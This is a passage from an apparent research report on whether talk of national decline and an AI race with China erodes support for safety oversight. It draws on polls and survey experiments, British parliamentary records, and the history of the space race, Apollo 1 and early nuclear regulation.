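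The article about staying ahead of China changed very little. Only the message quoting Musk had a clear effect, lowering agreement with more military AI investment by 27 percent. But everyone in the study, including the control group, had first read that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. The comparison therefore measures the effect of more race framing on people who had already read some, and it can't show the effect of that first exposure.

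A poll for a conservative group found a much bigger shift. America's New Majority Project (2024) asked 2,000 registered voters in May 2024 whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible or policies that limit its development. At first, 19 percent chose speed and 66 percent chose limits. After the same voters had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 33 percent chose speed and 50 percent chose limits. The poll had no control group, so some of the change may reflect respondents guessing what the pollsters wanted. Even so, it is the most direct sign that the prospect of falling behind can weaken public support for restraint, though half of the voters still wanted limits.

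Short messages can change opinion on AI rules. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans in which reading a positive account of AI's environmental effects reduced support for regulation. The account promised benefits without mentioning a rival or a loss. An experiment on decline would need to test promised benefits separately from warnings of loss or rivalry, because most speeches about national renewal contain both.

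### Safety or speed when a rival is named

Many Americans already believe the United States is behind China in AI. In June 2026, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 36 percent of 3,488 adults thought China was more advanced in AI, and 12 percent thought the United States was. The belief predates current AI models. In the 2018 survey, 52 percent rated China's AI research as above average or best in the world, and 46 percent said the same of America's, although Zhang and Dafoe cite figures that put the U.S. share of the world's AI companies at 42 percent and China's at 23 percent.

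RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reported that 72 percent of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of U.S. leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. In Pew's survey, which used a stricter scale, 43 percent called it extremely or very important.

Most people prefer caution on AI when pollsters make them choose, but the margin varies widely. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a Gallup question that presented slower development as a consequence of safety rules. *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that favors a more cautious approach to AI. TIME reported an earlier poll by the same organization. The polling firm Public First asked about letting a country like China take the lead.

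| Poll | What the question set against caution | Caution | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Slower development | 80% | 9% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Helping American firms develop AI quickly | 69% | 19% |
| America's New Majority Project, first answer | Developing AI as quickly as possible | 66% | 19% |
| America's New Majority Project, second answer | The same, after considering a Chinese lead | 50% | 33% |
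| TIME, 2024 poll | Outpacing China to a decisive advantage | 50% | 23% |
| Public First | Staying at the frontier | 35% | 43% |

Support for caution is lowest when respondents are told explicitly that a rival may win, but the polls differ in wording and samples, and only the two rows from America's New Majority Project compare the same people. Swartz, however, reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 wanted stricter rules even if this ceded the lead to China.

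People can also find a competitiveness argument convincing and still reject its conclusion. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) describes a survey in which 1,202 adults read arguments for and against each proposal. In the questionnaire, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), one argument against a treaty banning autonomous weapons was that countries outside the treaty would gain an advantage and that such weapons would spare civilians and soldiers. Sixty percent found this argument convincing, but 74 percent still favored the treaty, down from 81 percent a year earlier.

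People can want to beat a rival without wanting fewer rules. In the 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, 71 percent of respondents prioritized keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and preserving a strategic advantage, while 17 percent prioritized giving developers freedom to innovate. Voters who think this way could see a warning about China as a reason for tighter security requirements.

Comparisons between countries suggest that national position matters somewhat. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, asking them to choose between pairs of imaginary policies whose features varied at random (a conjoint experiment). Policies that put safety first did 12 percentage points better than policies that put innovation first, a gap roughly four times as large as those between public and private control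 or between international and national rules. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and not statistically distinguishable from zero in China (p = 0.072). None of the policies mentioned a rival, so the study measures how people rank safety and innovation without a warning about losing.

For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026. Across six military uses of AI, people who saw greater risks in the technology were somewhat more supportive, although the researchers had expected them to be less so. The researchers suggest that some respondents may see military AI as a strategic necessity, but the survey cannot confirm this. Fully autonomous lethal force was still the least popular use in every country.

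### From survey answers to official decisions

Survey experiments usually have people read a single paragraph once, whereas the public hears decline narratives for years, from many speakers and alongside rebuttals. A weak experimental result may therefore mean that the message is unpersuasive or that subjects had already absorbed it. The effect of a single text may also fade, though Alexander Coppock and colleagues found in 2018 that newspaper opinion pieces had lasting effects on both the general public and policy experts.

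The people in these surveys also don't decide whether a reactor gets a license or a model gets a safety test. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favored safety less strongly than others did, so averages for the whole public may overstate the caution of people closer to power. But the same group was more favorable to government authority over technology companies. Serving regulators, who get the blame for accidents, might differ from both this group and the general public. An experiment that asked regulators to rule on a realistic application, after half of them had read a warning of national decline, would be far more informative than another poll.

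People can also say in a survey that they favor government testing of AI without weighing it against taxes or immigration when they vote, or noticing when an agency quietly loses staff. In the Program for Public Consultation's survey, 79 percent wanted government tests before AI could make important decisions about people's lives. The survey began a week after the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opposed such regulation.

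## Counting decline talk in political speech

Experiments can show how people react to a story of national decline, but to find out how often politicians tell one, researchers search records of what politicians said. Parliamentary records are especially useful because they give the date and speaker of nearly every speech.

### Britain's parliamentary record

Ralston searched Hansard, the official record of debates in the UK Parliament, from 1946 to 2004. He counted every appearance of the stem "declin" and the number of speeches that contained it. Both counts include irrelevant passages, since a minister might have declined an invitation or welcomed a decline in infant deaths. For a third count, he compiled a dictionary of relevant words and kept only passages in which one appeared within nine words of the stem.

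All three counts rose steeply in the late 1970s and peaked in the 1980s. The number of speeches containing the stem rose from about 300 a year at the start of the period to more than 1,000 at the peak. On a scale where the lowest year is 0 and the highest is 1, mentions rose by about 0.4 in the thirty years to 1975, and the score then more than doubled in five years. Ralston found a similar trend after adjusting for the number of words spoken, so longer debates do not explain it.

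He checked the method on only twenty randomly chosen passages. Even if all twenty were relevant, as many as 14 percent of the rest could plausibly be irrelevant. Irrelevant passages could change the size of the rise, but they would change its timing only if they suddenly became more common in the late 1970s.

Talk of British decline took off as the decline itself was ending. Britain's share of the great powers' combined GDP halved from 14 percent in 1946 to 7 percent in 1970. Its score on an index of national capabilities, which combines population, industry and military strength, also fell faster in the 1950s and 1960s than later. Its share measured by GDP per person shrank by about 0.5 percent a year until 1970, but by only 0.08 percent a year in the 1970s.

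The mismatch is less striking if declinism responds to how far a country has fallen rather than how fast it is falling, since Britain had lost a great deal of ground by 1979. But it had already lost most of that ground by 1974, when neither main party made decline a central theme in either of that year's two elections. By Ralston's measures, the 1979 campaign contained twice as much declinist rhetoric as both 1974 campaigns combined.

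### Opposition brokers and bad news

Ralston tests two rival explanations of when politicians talk about decline. On the "objectivist" account, they do so when decline happens, but the British figures don't fit this. On the "perceptual lag" account, they take years to notice it. But Ralston cites a study that Prime Minister Harold Macmillan commissioned in 1959 and kept top secret, which predicted that Britain's relative power would "certainly decline" in the 1960s. Macmillan had told the public in 1957 that most of them had "never had it so good", and his party campaigned on peace and prosperity in 1959. Officials had noticed the decline, but party leaders chose not to campaign on it.

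A defender of the lag account could reply that it was voters who lagged. Ralston quotes the journalist Peter Jenkins, who wrote in 1978 that Britain's relative decline had been "something of a novelty" as a subject in 1974 and had since become commonplace. That remark is as consistent with a public that was catching up as it is with Ralston's own theory.

In Ralston's theory, talk of decline embarrasses whoever is in power, so opposition parties have more reason to use it, but their leaders have often governed recently and share the blame. The most credible declinist is what Ralston calls an opposition broker, someone who belongs to a party but not to its establishment and who connects groups that otherwise have little contact. A broker also needs bad news, such as a military defeat, a recession or a rival's success, to make the story believable.

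Edward Heath's Conservatives, in government until early 1974, wanted to advertise their record. Harold Wilson, the Labour leader, argued against attacking the record of his own 1964–70 government. After the Conservatives lost both 1974 elections, Margaret Thatcher and her ally Keith Joseph connected disaffected Conservatives with free-market economists, business people and journalists, largely through a new think tank, the Centre for Policy Studies. *Stepping Stones*, a 1977 strategy paper by two people in this circle, urged a future Thatcher government to reverse the country's economic decline. John Davies, a Conservative from Heath's era, objected that Britain's prospects were better than those of France or Germany. The strikes of 1978–79, known as the Winter of Discontent, then gave Thatcher vivid examples of decline.

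Comparing 1974 with 1979 is a reasonable test because Britain had strikes and inflation in both years, and only the later election had brokers. But it is one comparison in one country, and part of the count doesn't fit the theory well. Declinism peaked in the 1980s, after Thatcher took office, when the theory predicts that her government would play decline down. Because the main count combines all speakers, it can't show whether the 1980s speeches came from ministers blaming their predecessors or from Labour members blaming ministers for unemployment. A count by party would help to settle this.

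### The Falklands War

Ralston also describes Thatcher's decision to fight for the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, as a consequence of her declinism. Early in her premiership, her government had explored a "lease-back" arrangement for the islands with Argentina. When Argentina invaded in April 1982, she sent a naval task force 8,000 miles, although it would take three weeks to arrive and would face air attacks and entrenched troops. Ian Gilmour, a Conservative critic, expected the result to make the failed Suez invasion of 1956 "look like common sense".

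Thatcher wrote in her memoirs that British foreign policy since Suez had been "one long retreat". John Nott, her defence secretary, later recalled that she had decided from the outset that only a military defeat of Argentina could restore national honor. Prospect theory predicts that a leader who measures losses from the country's former standing will make this kind of choice.

Both recollections date from after the victory, when it was easy to describe the decision as a bold stand against decline. Michael Foot, the leader of the Labour opposition, also supported sending the task force, so a prime minister without Thatcher's views might have done the same. The case concerns a war and involved no regulator or safety rule.

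Ralston hypothesizes that declinists tend to adopt policies opposite to those of the previous establishment, but he says that he does not test this. If he is right, the direction of any change in oversight depends on whom the declinist replaces.

### Race talk about AI

No one seems to have built a comparable long series for AI, and the existing studies mostly examine how AI development is framed as a race. In *When the chips are down* (April 2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues trace how technology companies and investors promoted the idea of a US–China AI race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, cites that paper to support its claim that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States.

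One of the four published much of the material in a Transformer article, which traces the policies that named companies, investors and officials wanted when they talked about China. It begins in 2017, when China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Executives then cited the AI race with China to resist regulation, and defense companies cited it to seek contracts. Between 2021 and 2024, the Pentagon's AI budget request grew from about $800 million to $1.8 billion. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, the head of Scale AI bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America "must win the AI war".

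This method is good for identifying who told the story and what they asked for, but it can't show how common the story was, because the article describes no comparable group of executives who lobbied without mentioning China. The article also discloses that Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is among the organizations it describes as influencing Biden's policy.

The article's one count covers OpenAI's comments on the planned AI Action Plan, which mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every policy proposal, including those for faster data center construction and looser copyright limits on training data. Abiri also quotes Google's comments, which described a "global AI competition" whose outcome would depend on policy decisions. The figure of 30 is hard to interpret without the document's length or the same count for other submissions. The government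 received more than 10,000 comments on the plan, so a researcher could compare AI companies with universities, unions and private citizens.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that almost only people in the West promote the stronger versions of the race story. Chinese documents give this some support. According to Transformer, China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention artificial general intelligence, and the five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for it. Published plans show that the two governments describe AI differently to their own publics, though they are weak evidence about secret programs. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews academic and policy writing and concludes that securitization largely drives the cold war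 framing, because officials and commentators see AI's combined civilian and military uses as vital to national security.

Leach sorted passages from the Senate's AI oversight hearings, most of them about three lines long, into themes. One theme was "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are building technology that promotes the country's values and interests. William Dally of the chip company NVIDIA, for example, asked senators to weigh security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead", which describes a lead to protect rather than a decline. Leach doesn't report how often each theme appeared, so it is unclear how much of the 15 hours of hearings AI nationalism took up.

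She writes that industry representatives laid out these ideas and senators then took them up, but her examples don't establish that order. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, worried at the first hearing about AI that would reinforce the values of the Chinese Communist Party, and Dally testified at the third.

### A count across 33 parliaments

The largest count, in *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg 2026), concerns AI and work. It began with 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A multilingual keyword search found 19,411 that might concern AI. A language model then classified each of these without being given the speaker's party, and identified 5,317 that linked AI to work. In a check of 538 speeches, the model and a human coder agreed on relevance 97.8 percent of the time.

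The share of speeches matching the keyword search rose from 1.06 percent in 2023 to 1.70 percent in early 2026. Of the responses speakers proposed to AI's effects on work, 55.2 percent involved promoting or investing in the technology and 21.8 percent involved regulating or restricting it. Most of the rest concerned training. Speakers who saw AI as a threat to workers leaned strongly toward regulation.

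Governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to present AI as an opportunity. Ralston describes opposition politicians as warning that the nation is failing, but on AI and work they more often warn about the technology, usually while demanding more oversight.

Chueri and Törnberg did not code decline narratives, and their categories would hide some of them. They counted claims about competitiveness as claims of opportunity, so a speaker who said the country must adopt AI or fall behind would probably be counted as an optimist. They suggest that radical-right parties see AI in terms of national competitiveness and the danger of falling behind, but they did not measure this.

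Comparing countries is also difficult because the same word can mean different things in each. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) used semantic network analysis, which maps words that appear together, on official AI policy texts from 2023 to 2025. EU texts treated AI as a product to certify, American texts as a system to optimize, and Chinese texts as infrastructure for governing society. A simple count of "safety" across the three would combine different ideas.

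### Words and rules

Counts are good evidence of when talk of decline rose and, when researchers separate the speakers, of who spread it, but they are much weaker evidence of why a rule changed. Britain's Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work Act, which set up a national safety inspectorate, in 1974, shortly before declinism rose sharply. An official committee under Lord Robens had recommended the reform in 1972, and its work would explain the timing even if talk of decline had no effect on safety law. The timing is therefore weak evidence that declinism weakens oversight.

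Governments also put more in their plans than they carry out. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026), a study of AI policy in thirteen African countries and the African Union, warns that national strategies often include aspirations that governments can't soon implement. A researcher who counted promises of national renewal in such documents would learn what governments wanted to emphasize, but little about whether inspectors' powers had changed.

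Officials can fear decline in private and never mention it in public. Hansard contained little declinism in 1959, when Macmillan's officials were secretly predicting decline. Axios reported in January 2025 that Biden's senior officials had been unusually blunt about China in private and that, whatever they said in public, they calculated every move to stop it from winning in AI. A government could relax oversight out of this kind of fear, and a count of decline talk in its speeches would show almost no trace of it.

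The opposite error is to credit a loud campaign with an outcome that had other causes. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website against SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful AI models. The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but in his veto message he objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings. A count would show many warnings about China before the veto, but not whether they influenced Newsom, whether he would have vetoed the bill without them, or whether his public reason was his real one.

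Researchers could better test whether talk of decline influences votes by following individual legislators. The evidence for influence would be stronger if members who had defended a safety rule began to talk about decline shortly before voting to drop it, while those who kept defending it did not. Some members might still have changed their minds first and picked up the language afterwards, and only letters, diaries or minutes could show which came first.

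## The space race: what the records show about haste and safety

The minutes, private memos and secret estimates of the American space race are now open, so historians can compare what officials told the public with what they told one another.

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, and American politicians and editors soon treated it as proof that their country was falling behind. Richard Russell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, said the Russians now had "the ultimate weapon", a missile that could carry hydrogen bombs across oceans. Robert Hotz, the editor of Aviation Week, asked how a country with far fewer resources had caught up with the United States and perhaps overtaken it. Lyndon Johnson, then the Senate majority leader, began planning a public investigation on the night of the launch. According to NASA's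 history of the period, he saw an issue that mattered to the nation and could also help his career and his party.

### Eisenhower and the missile gap

President Dwight Eisenhower tried to calm the country, telling reporters on 9 October that the Soviets had "put one small ball in the air", but the remark made him seem out of touch. According to Erickson's *Into the Unknown Together* (2005), photographs from U-2 spy planes had convinced him that a large Soviet missile force was very unlikely, but he could not publish them without compromising the flights. His officials also saw an advantage in Sputnik, because no country had protested when it passed overhead, which helped to establish that American spy satellites could fly over other countries. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, told the president that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally". Unlike in Macmillan's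 Britain, where officials predicted decline in secret while the prime minister campaigned on prosperity, the private assessment in Washington was calmer than the public one.

The best-known official warning of the period originated before Sputnik. The State Department's *Editorial Note* traces it to April 1957, when the National Security Council ordered several studies of shelters and civil defense. One panel, named after its first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither, also examined nuclear deterrence and reported on 7 November. The panel warned that the Soviet threat might become critical in 1959 or early 1960. It proposed spending $19 billion over five years on missiles and bombers and another $25 billion on air defenses and shelters, on top of a defense budget of $38 billion a year. Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production printed the report in 1976 as *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear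 Age*.

According to the National Security Council (1957) record of that day's meeting, Eisenhower responded that it was essential not to panic or become complacent, and asked how much of the national income Americans would be willing to give up. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, objected that the United States could "write off" its European allies if it built shelters and they could not. Eisenhower remarked that a group in the Kremlin would probably adopt the whole program regardless of its effect on the people, but that his own government could not.

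Eisenhower did not adopt the report. In December the Washington Post published a leaked account of it. The White House replied that the country was not militarily weak "at this time", according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Strength of U.S.* Defense spending rose for two years and then fell slightly, and by Erickson's figures its share of national output shrank from 9.9 to 9.1 percent in the three years after Sputnik. More than ninety experts and staff had worked on the report, but its warning of decline changed little while Eisenhower was president.

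Belief in a missile gap outlasted Eisenhower's resistance. In 1959 American intelligence agencies projected that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 long-range missiles on launchers by mid-1961, and Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961, with much better evidence, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* cut the agencies' estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented, estimating about 50. The Soviets did have 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, mostly aimed at Europe. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* concludes that the real gap favored the United States.

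In a 1968 draft talking paper, *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, the CIA conceded that the official estimates had contributed to the crisis but denied that they had caused it. It blamed the impression that Soviet missile tests and spaceflights had made on estimators, politicians and the public. The agency had an interest in that explanation, but the Gaither panel's work partly supports it, because the panel had compared the United States and the Soviet Union by projecting recent Soviet growth forward. Kennedy's administration later obtained more money for many of the weapons the panel had recommended.

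### Scientists and a civilian space agency

The alarm over Sputnik also gave independent scientists more power over military programs. In November 1957 Eisenhower appointed James Killian, the president of MIT, as his science adviser, and brought a group of outside scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. Herbert York, a senior Pentagon research official, recalled that the committee reviewed "virtually every program of the Department of Defense" and that few ideas got far without its approval. Thomas Gates, Eisenhower's last defense secretary, thought the scientists had "great veto power". Because they did not run the programs they judged, their influence strengthened oversight, though it depended on Eisenhower's trust. Killian thought that Eisenhower overestimated how objective scientists could be.

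Killian also had to recommend who should run the space program, which the armed services wanted to control. In a December 1957 memo, he argued that Pentagon control might limit research to narrow military objectives and make American science look warlike to other countries. Congress created the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) in 1958 by expanding an existing civilian research body. This also suited Eisenhower, who wanted space to look peaceful so that nobody would challenge the spy satellites.

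Samuel Huntington considered the Sputnik scare the first wave of American declinism and thought such alarms were useful. Both institutions could support his view. But NASA, though under civilian control, oversaw its own safety. It designed its spacecraft, hired the companies that built them, ran the tests and decided whether the tests were dangerous, and no outside regulator had to approve a launch.

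### Choosing a race

On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth. Within days, a CIA-backed invasion of Cuba failed at the Bay of Pigs. On 20 April Kennedy asked Johnson, now his vice president, to survey the options. In *Memorandum for Vice President*, Kennedy (1961) asked whether any space program "promises dramatic results in which we could win", and whether people were working 24 hours a day on existing programs and, if not, why not.

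Johnson (1961) replied eight days later, in *Evaluation of Space Program*, with a decline narrative. He argued that other countries would align themselves with whichever power they expected to win in the long run, and that they increasingly judged this by achievements in space. Without a strong effort now, he wrote, the Soviet advantage would grow until "we will not be able to catch up, let alone assume leadership". He thought the United States could conceivably be first to land men on the Moon by 1966 or 1967. Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy head, also gave 1967 as a possible date, assuming an accelerated effort, in *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*.

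Johnson's reply called for a bold program that took "every practical precaution" to protect the people who flew. But he consulted mostly generals, defense officials, NASA managers and Kennedy's science adviser, along with executives from a construction firm, an electricity company and a television network. None represented a body responsible for safety, because no such body existed.

On 25 May 1961 Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to a Moon landing before the end of the decade. NASA's annual spending rose from about $0.7 billion that year to a peak of about $5.9 billion in 1966, roughly 4.4 percent of the federal budget.

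The memos are better evidence of motive than the speeches, because Kennedy and Johnson wrote about falling behind when they were not addressing voters. Johnson, who had promoted space programs since Sputnik, might still have been trying to persuade Kennedy to back one. Eisenhower faced the same rival and much of the same rhetoric but refused to race for prestige, remarking in 1958 that "we didn't have any enemies on the moon". So Soviet success did not by itself produce a Moon program. The comparison is imperfect, because Gagarin's flight and the failed invasion of Cuba came after Eisenhower left office.

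### The fire on the launch pad

On 27 January 1967 the astronauts Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee entered an Apollo command module on its launch pad in Florida to rehearse a countdown. The flight, later named Apollo 1, was due to take them into orbit the next month. Technicians had filled the sealed cabin with pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly above normal air pressure. The cabin also held about 70 pounds of flammable netting, foam and Velcro, according to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a NASA history.

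At 6:31 p.m. one of the crew reported a fire. Investigators never found the exact source, but it was most likely an electrical arc near the floor. The hatch opened inward, so the rising pressure held it shut, and removing it took at least 90 seconds even under routine conditions. The cabin burst about 15 seconds after the report. Technicians needed almost five minutes to open the hatch, and by then the three men had died from breathing toxic gases.

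No firefighters or doctors were standing by, because NASA had not classed the test as hazardous. Benson and Faherty explain in *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport* (1978) that the label covered tests with fueled rockets, live explosives, high-pressure tanks and similar dangers. The rocket under the command module held no fuel. The existing rules therefore did not apply, and nobody had removed a safety rule or overruled an inspector. The Apollo 204 Review Board, which conducted the official investigation, called the test "extremely hazardous" in its *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations*.

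### Deadline or complacency

Critics blamed the tragedy on the race to the Moon. Senator William Fulbright traced it to the "inflexible, but meaningless, goal" of getting there by 1970. The New York Times called the timetable "technically senseless" and "highly dangerous", and the columnist Walter Lippmann deplored a rush driven by pride.

There is some evidence of haste before the Apollo 1 fire. The spacecraft arrived in Florida with 113 significant engineering orders unfinished, and engineers issued another 623 after delivery. Test teams worked around the clock from August, taking off only Christmas and New Year's Day. NASA issued 209 pages of revised test procedures the evening before the fire, leaving staff too little time to learn them, although the Apollo 204 Review Board found that this did not contribute to the accident.

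The most telling evidence came from James Webb, the head of NASA, who testified in November 1967 that the redesigned spacecraft drew partly on knowledge that NASA already had before the fire but "could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule". He cited the removal of combustible material as one improvement but did not make clear whether NASA had put off that change to save time.

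In *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences, which oversaw NASA, instead attributed the failure to "overconfidence and complacency" after years of safe work with pure oxygen. Astronauts had flown 16 earlier Mercury and Gemini missions in cabins filled with the same gas without a serious accident.

There had been warnings about the danger of fire. In a 1964 report commissioned by NASA, the medical researcher Emmanuel Roth said that even supposedly flameproof materials would burn in pure oxygen. The same year, a scientist at North American Aviation, the company that built the command module, published an article warning that the danger was greatest on the launch pad. Oxygen fires had broken out at several test sites since then. According to Brooks, Grimwood and Swenson's *Chariots for Apollo* (1979), an executive at General Electric warned Apollo's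 spacecraft manager about fires on the ground four months before the accident.

The timing supports the complacency explanation. Kurt Debus, who ran the launch center, told Congress that the practice of testing in pure oxygen went back to Alan Shepard's flight on 5 May 1961, twenty days before Kennedy announced the deadline. Four days after the Apollo fire, another fire in pure oxygen killed two airmen in an Air Force test chamber in Texas, so people outside the Moon program were making the same mistake.

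Several dangerous features also began as attempts to protect the crew. NASA's engineers rejected a quick-opening hatch like those on its earlier spacecraft because it might open by accident in space. They left out a fire extinguisher partly because some systems gave off toxic fumes. They chose pure oxygen because they judged it safer, simpler and lighter than a mixture of gases. Each decision guarded against a danger in flight, but nobody checked their combined effect on the ground.

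Frank Borman, the astronaut on the review board, rejected both explanations. He told Congress that the cause was an oversight, not negligence or overconfidence, and that nobody had seriously considered a fire in the spacecraft during a ground test. The senators were also partial. They wanted the program to continue and called the prospect of missing the date "regrettable", while Fulbright had opposed the program for years.

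Complacency better explains why NASA called the test safe, since a slower program with the same assumption would probably have run the same test. The deadline better explains why an unfinished spacecraft reached the pad and why this crew still had the old hatch, which NASA already planned to replace on later spacecraft, mainly to make spacewalks easier. Haste probably made the error worse by leaving people less time to question a practice that had always worked.

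### A critical report that Congress did not see

The deadline had also led NASA to examine its main contractor. In late 1965 General Samuel Phillips, the director of Apollo, took a team to North American Aviation in California because the company kept falling behind schedule. On 19 December he sent its president a harsh critique of the company's management. He described technical problems as well as delays, and expressed "little confidence" that the company would meet its commitments. When the team returned the following April, Phillips thought the company was moving in the right direction.

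NASA did not tell Congress about General Phillips's review. When Senator Walter Mondale asked about it on 27 February 1967, one NASA official answered, "I know of no unusual General Phillips report." Committee members eventually got the report from an unofficial source. Webb and his colleagues had refused to supply it, arguing that publicity could damage NASA's relations with its contractors. Britain's government had also held back much of its inquiry into the 1957 Windscale reactor fire.

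The denials had a weak defense, because Phillips had sent his findings as notes attached to a letter. But Mondale pointed out that the notes were titled "NASA Review Team Report" and used the word "report" at least ten times.

NASA testified that the problems Phillips had found did not cause the fire. In additional views printed with the committee's report, Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy did not claim otherwise, but they noted that the command module that burned had been on the production line during his inspection. The review dealt mainly with management, schedules and technical faults. Reading it earlier would probably not have alerted senators to the oxygen danger, but it might have led them to ask about workmanship while the spacecraft was still in the factory. Brooke and Percy were disturbed that the company's failings might never have come to light without the fire.

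They proposed that NASA report any major contract, such as one worth more than $20 million, if it expected costs to run 15 percent over. NASA would also report repeated missed deadlines and any problem serious enough to need a special review like Phillips's. Mondale thought the problem was what NASA chose to disclose, accusing it of "swamping Congress with engineering details and starving it for policy and management information". By that account, Congress could receive thousands of pages and still not know that its largest space program was in trouble. Representative John Wydler also blamed Congress, telling Webb that NASA had "had it too easy" from his committee in the past.

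### Safety after the fire

NASA changed both the spacecraft and the way it reviewed safety. It classed every test in pure oxygen as hazardous, required emergency training for launch pad crews and ordered a quick-opening hatch. It strictly limited flammable material in the cabin, which the Senate committee considered the most important improvement. It later launched Apollo crews with a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen in the cabin.

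NASA also set up an Office of Flight Safety, separate from the managers who ran the flights, to review design, manufacturing and testing. In the 1967 law authorizing NASA's spending, Congress ordered the agency to appoint an Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel to examine its plans and warn of hazards. The panel could only advise, and the safety office still reported within NASA, but some people now had the job of looking for hazards without also having to meet a launch date.

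These checks came from three deaths and the hearings that followed, not from talk of national decline. President Johnson kept the goal of landing on the Moon by 1970. The committee recommended going ahead, but wanted safety to come first "even at the expense of target dates". Brooke and Percy wrote that a delay into the next decade "would in no way be a political or technical disaster".

NASA accepted delay when it had to, so the deadline was less rigid in practice than its critics had feared, at least after the fire. By January 1968 it expected the first crewed flight 17 or 18 months later than originally planned, because the redesign was a much larger job than it had first estimated. Its estimate of Apollo's total cost rose by $472 million, or about 2 percent, to $23.19 billion. *Chariots for Apollo* adds that the pause gave other late components, including the lunar module and the Saturn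 V rocket, time to catch up.

Reforms of this kind can also fade once flights become routine. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, a presidential commission titled one chapter of its report "The Silent Safety Program" and criticized cuts in NASA's safety staff.

### Two gambles that succeeded

NASA also took shortcuts that worked. Rocket engineers usually tested a large rocket in steps, adding a live upper stage only after the stage below had flown successfully. In 1963 George Mueller, who ran NASA's human spaceflight programs, ordered "all-up" testing instead, in which the first Saturn V would fly with every stage live and a spacecraft on top. This saved several launches and possibly years. The first flight, in November 1967, went almost perfectly.

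On the second flight, in April 1968, the rocket shook violently, two engines shut down early and another failed to restart in orbit. NASA had planned another unmanned test for the third Saturn V in the schedule it published in November 1967. Instead, after engineers had diagnosed the faults and tested repairs on the ground, the rocket carried Borman and two other astronauts around the Moon on Apollo 8 in December 1968. Managers had proposed the change that August because the lunar module was late and a flight to the Moon without it would keep the program moving. They also knew that the Soviets might soon send a crew around the Moon.

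Both decisions show that caution does not always require more steps. Flying all the stages together revealed interactions that separate tests might have missed, and ground tests replaced some of the flights NASA cut. If an outside regulator had insisted on the traditional sequence, it might have delayed the program by years without making it much safer.

Between 1968 and 1972 NASA sent nine crews to the Moon and brought all of them home, but this does not show that the risk was small. If each flight had carried a 10 percent chance of killing its crew, all nine crews would still have returned safely about 39 percent of the time. At 5 percent the figure is 63 percent, and at 1 percent it is 91 percent. The program could therefore have been quite safe or lucky. NASA had concluded from 16 safe Mercury and Gemini missions that pure oxygen was harmless, and using Apollo 8's return to justify the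 risks of that flight would repeat the mistake.

In April 1970 an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 on the way to the Moon, and the crew survived by using the lunar module as a lifeboat. Apollo 8 carried no lunar module, so the same explosion on the outward journey would almost certainly have killed Borman's crew.

Apollo's success does not prove that the hurry was necessary. The Soviet Moon rocket failed on all four of its launches between 1969 and 1972, so the United States could probably have landed several years later and still been first. American officials could not have known that in 1968, although they had already learned from the supposed missile gap how badly they could overestimate a secretive rival.

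## Nuclear power: promotion, prestige and safety in three countries

Unlike NASA's Moon program, American nuclear power had an outside safety regulator from the start, but the same agency was also responsible for getting reactors built. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a five-member civilian body, took over the wartime bomb program in 1947, when the government owned every reactor and all nuclear fuel. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended that monopoly and required the AEC both to encourage private companies to build power reactors and to license those reactors and protect the public from them. The AEC also continued to make nuclear weapons.

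### Why the hurry

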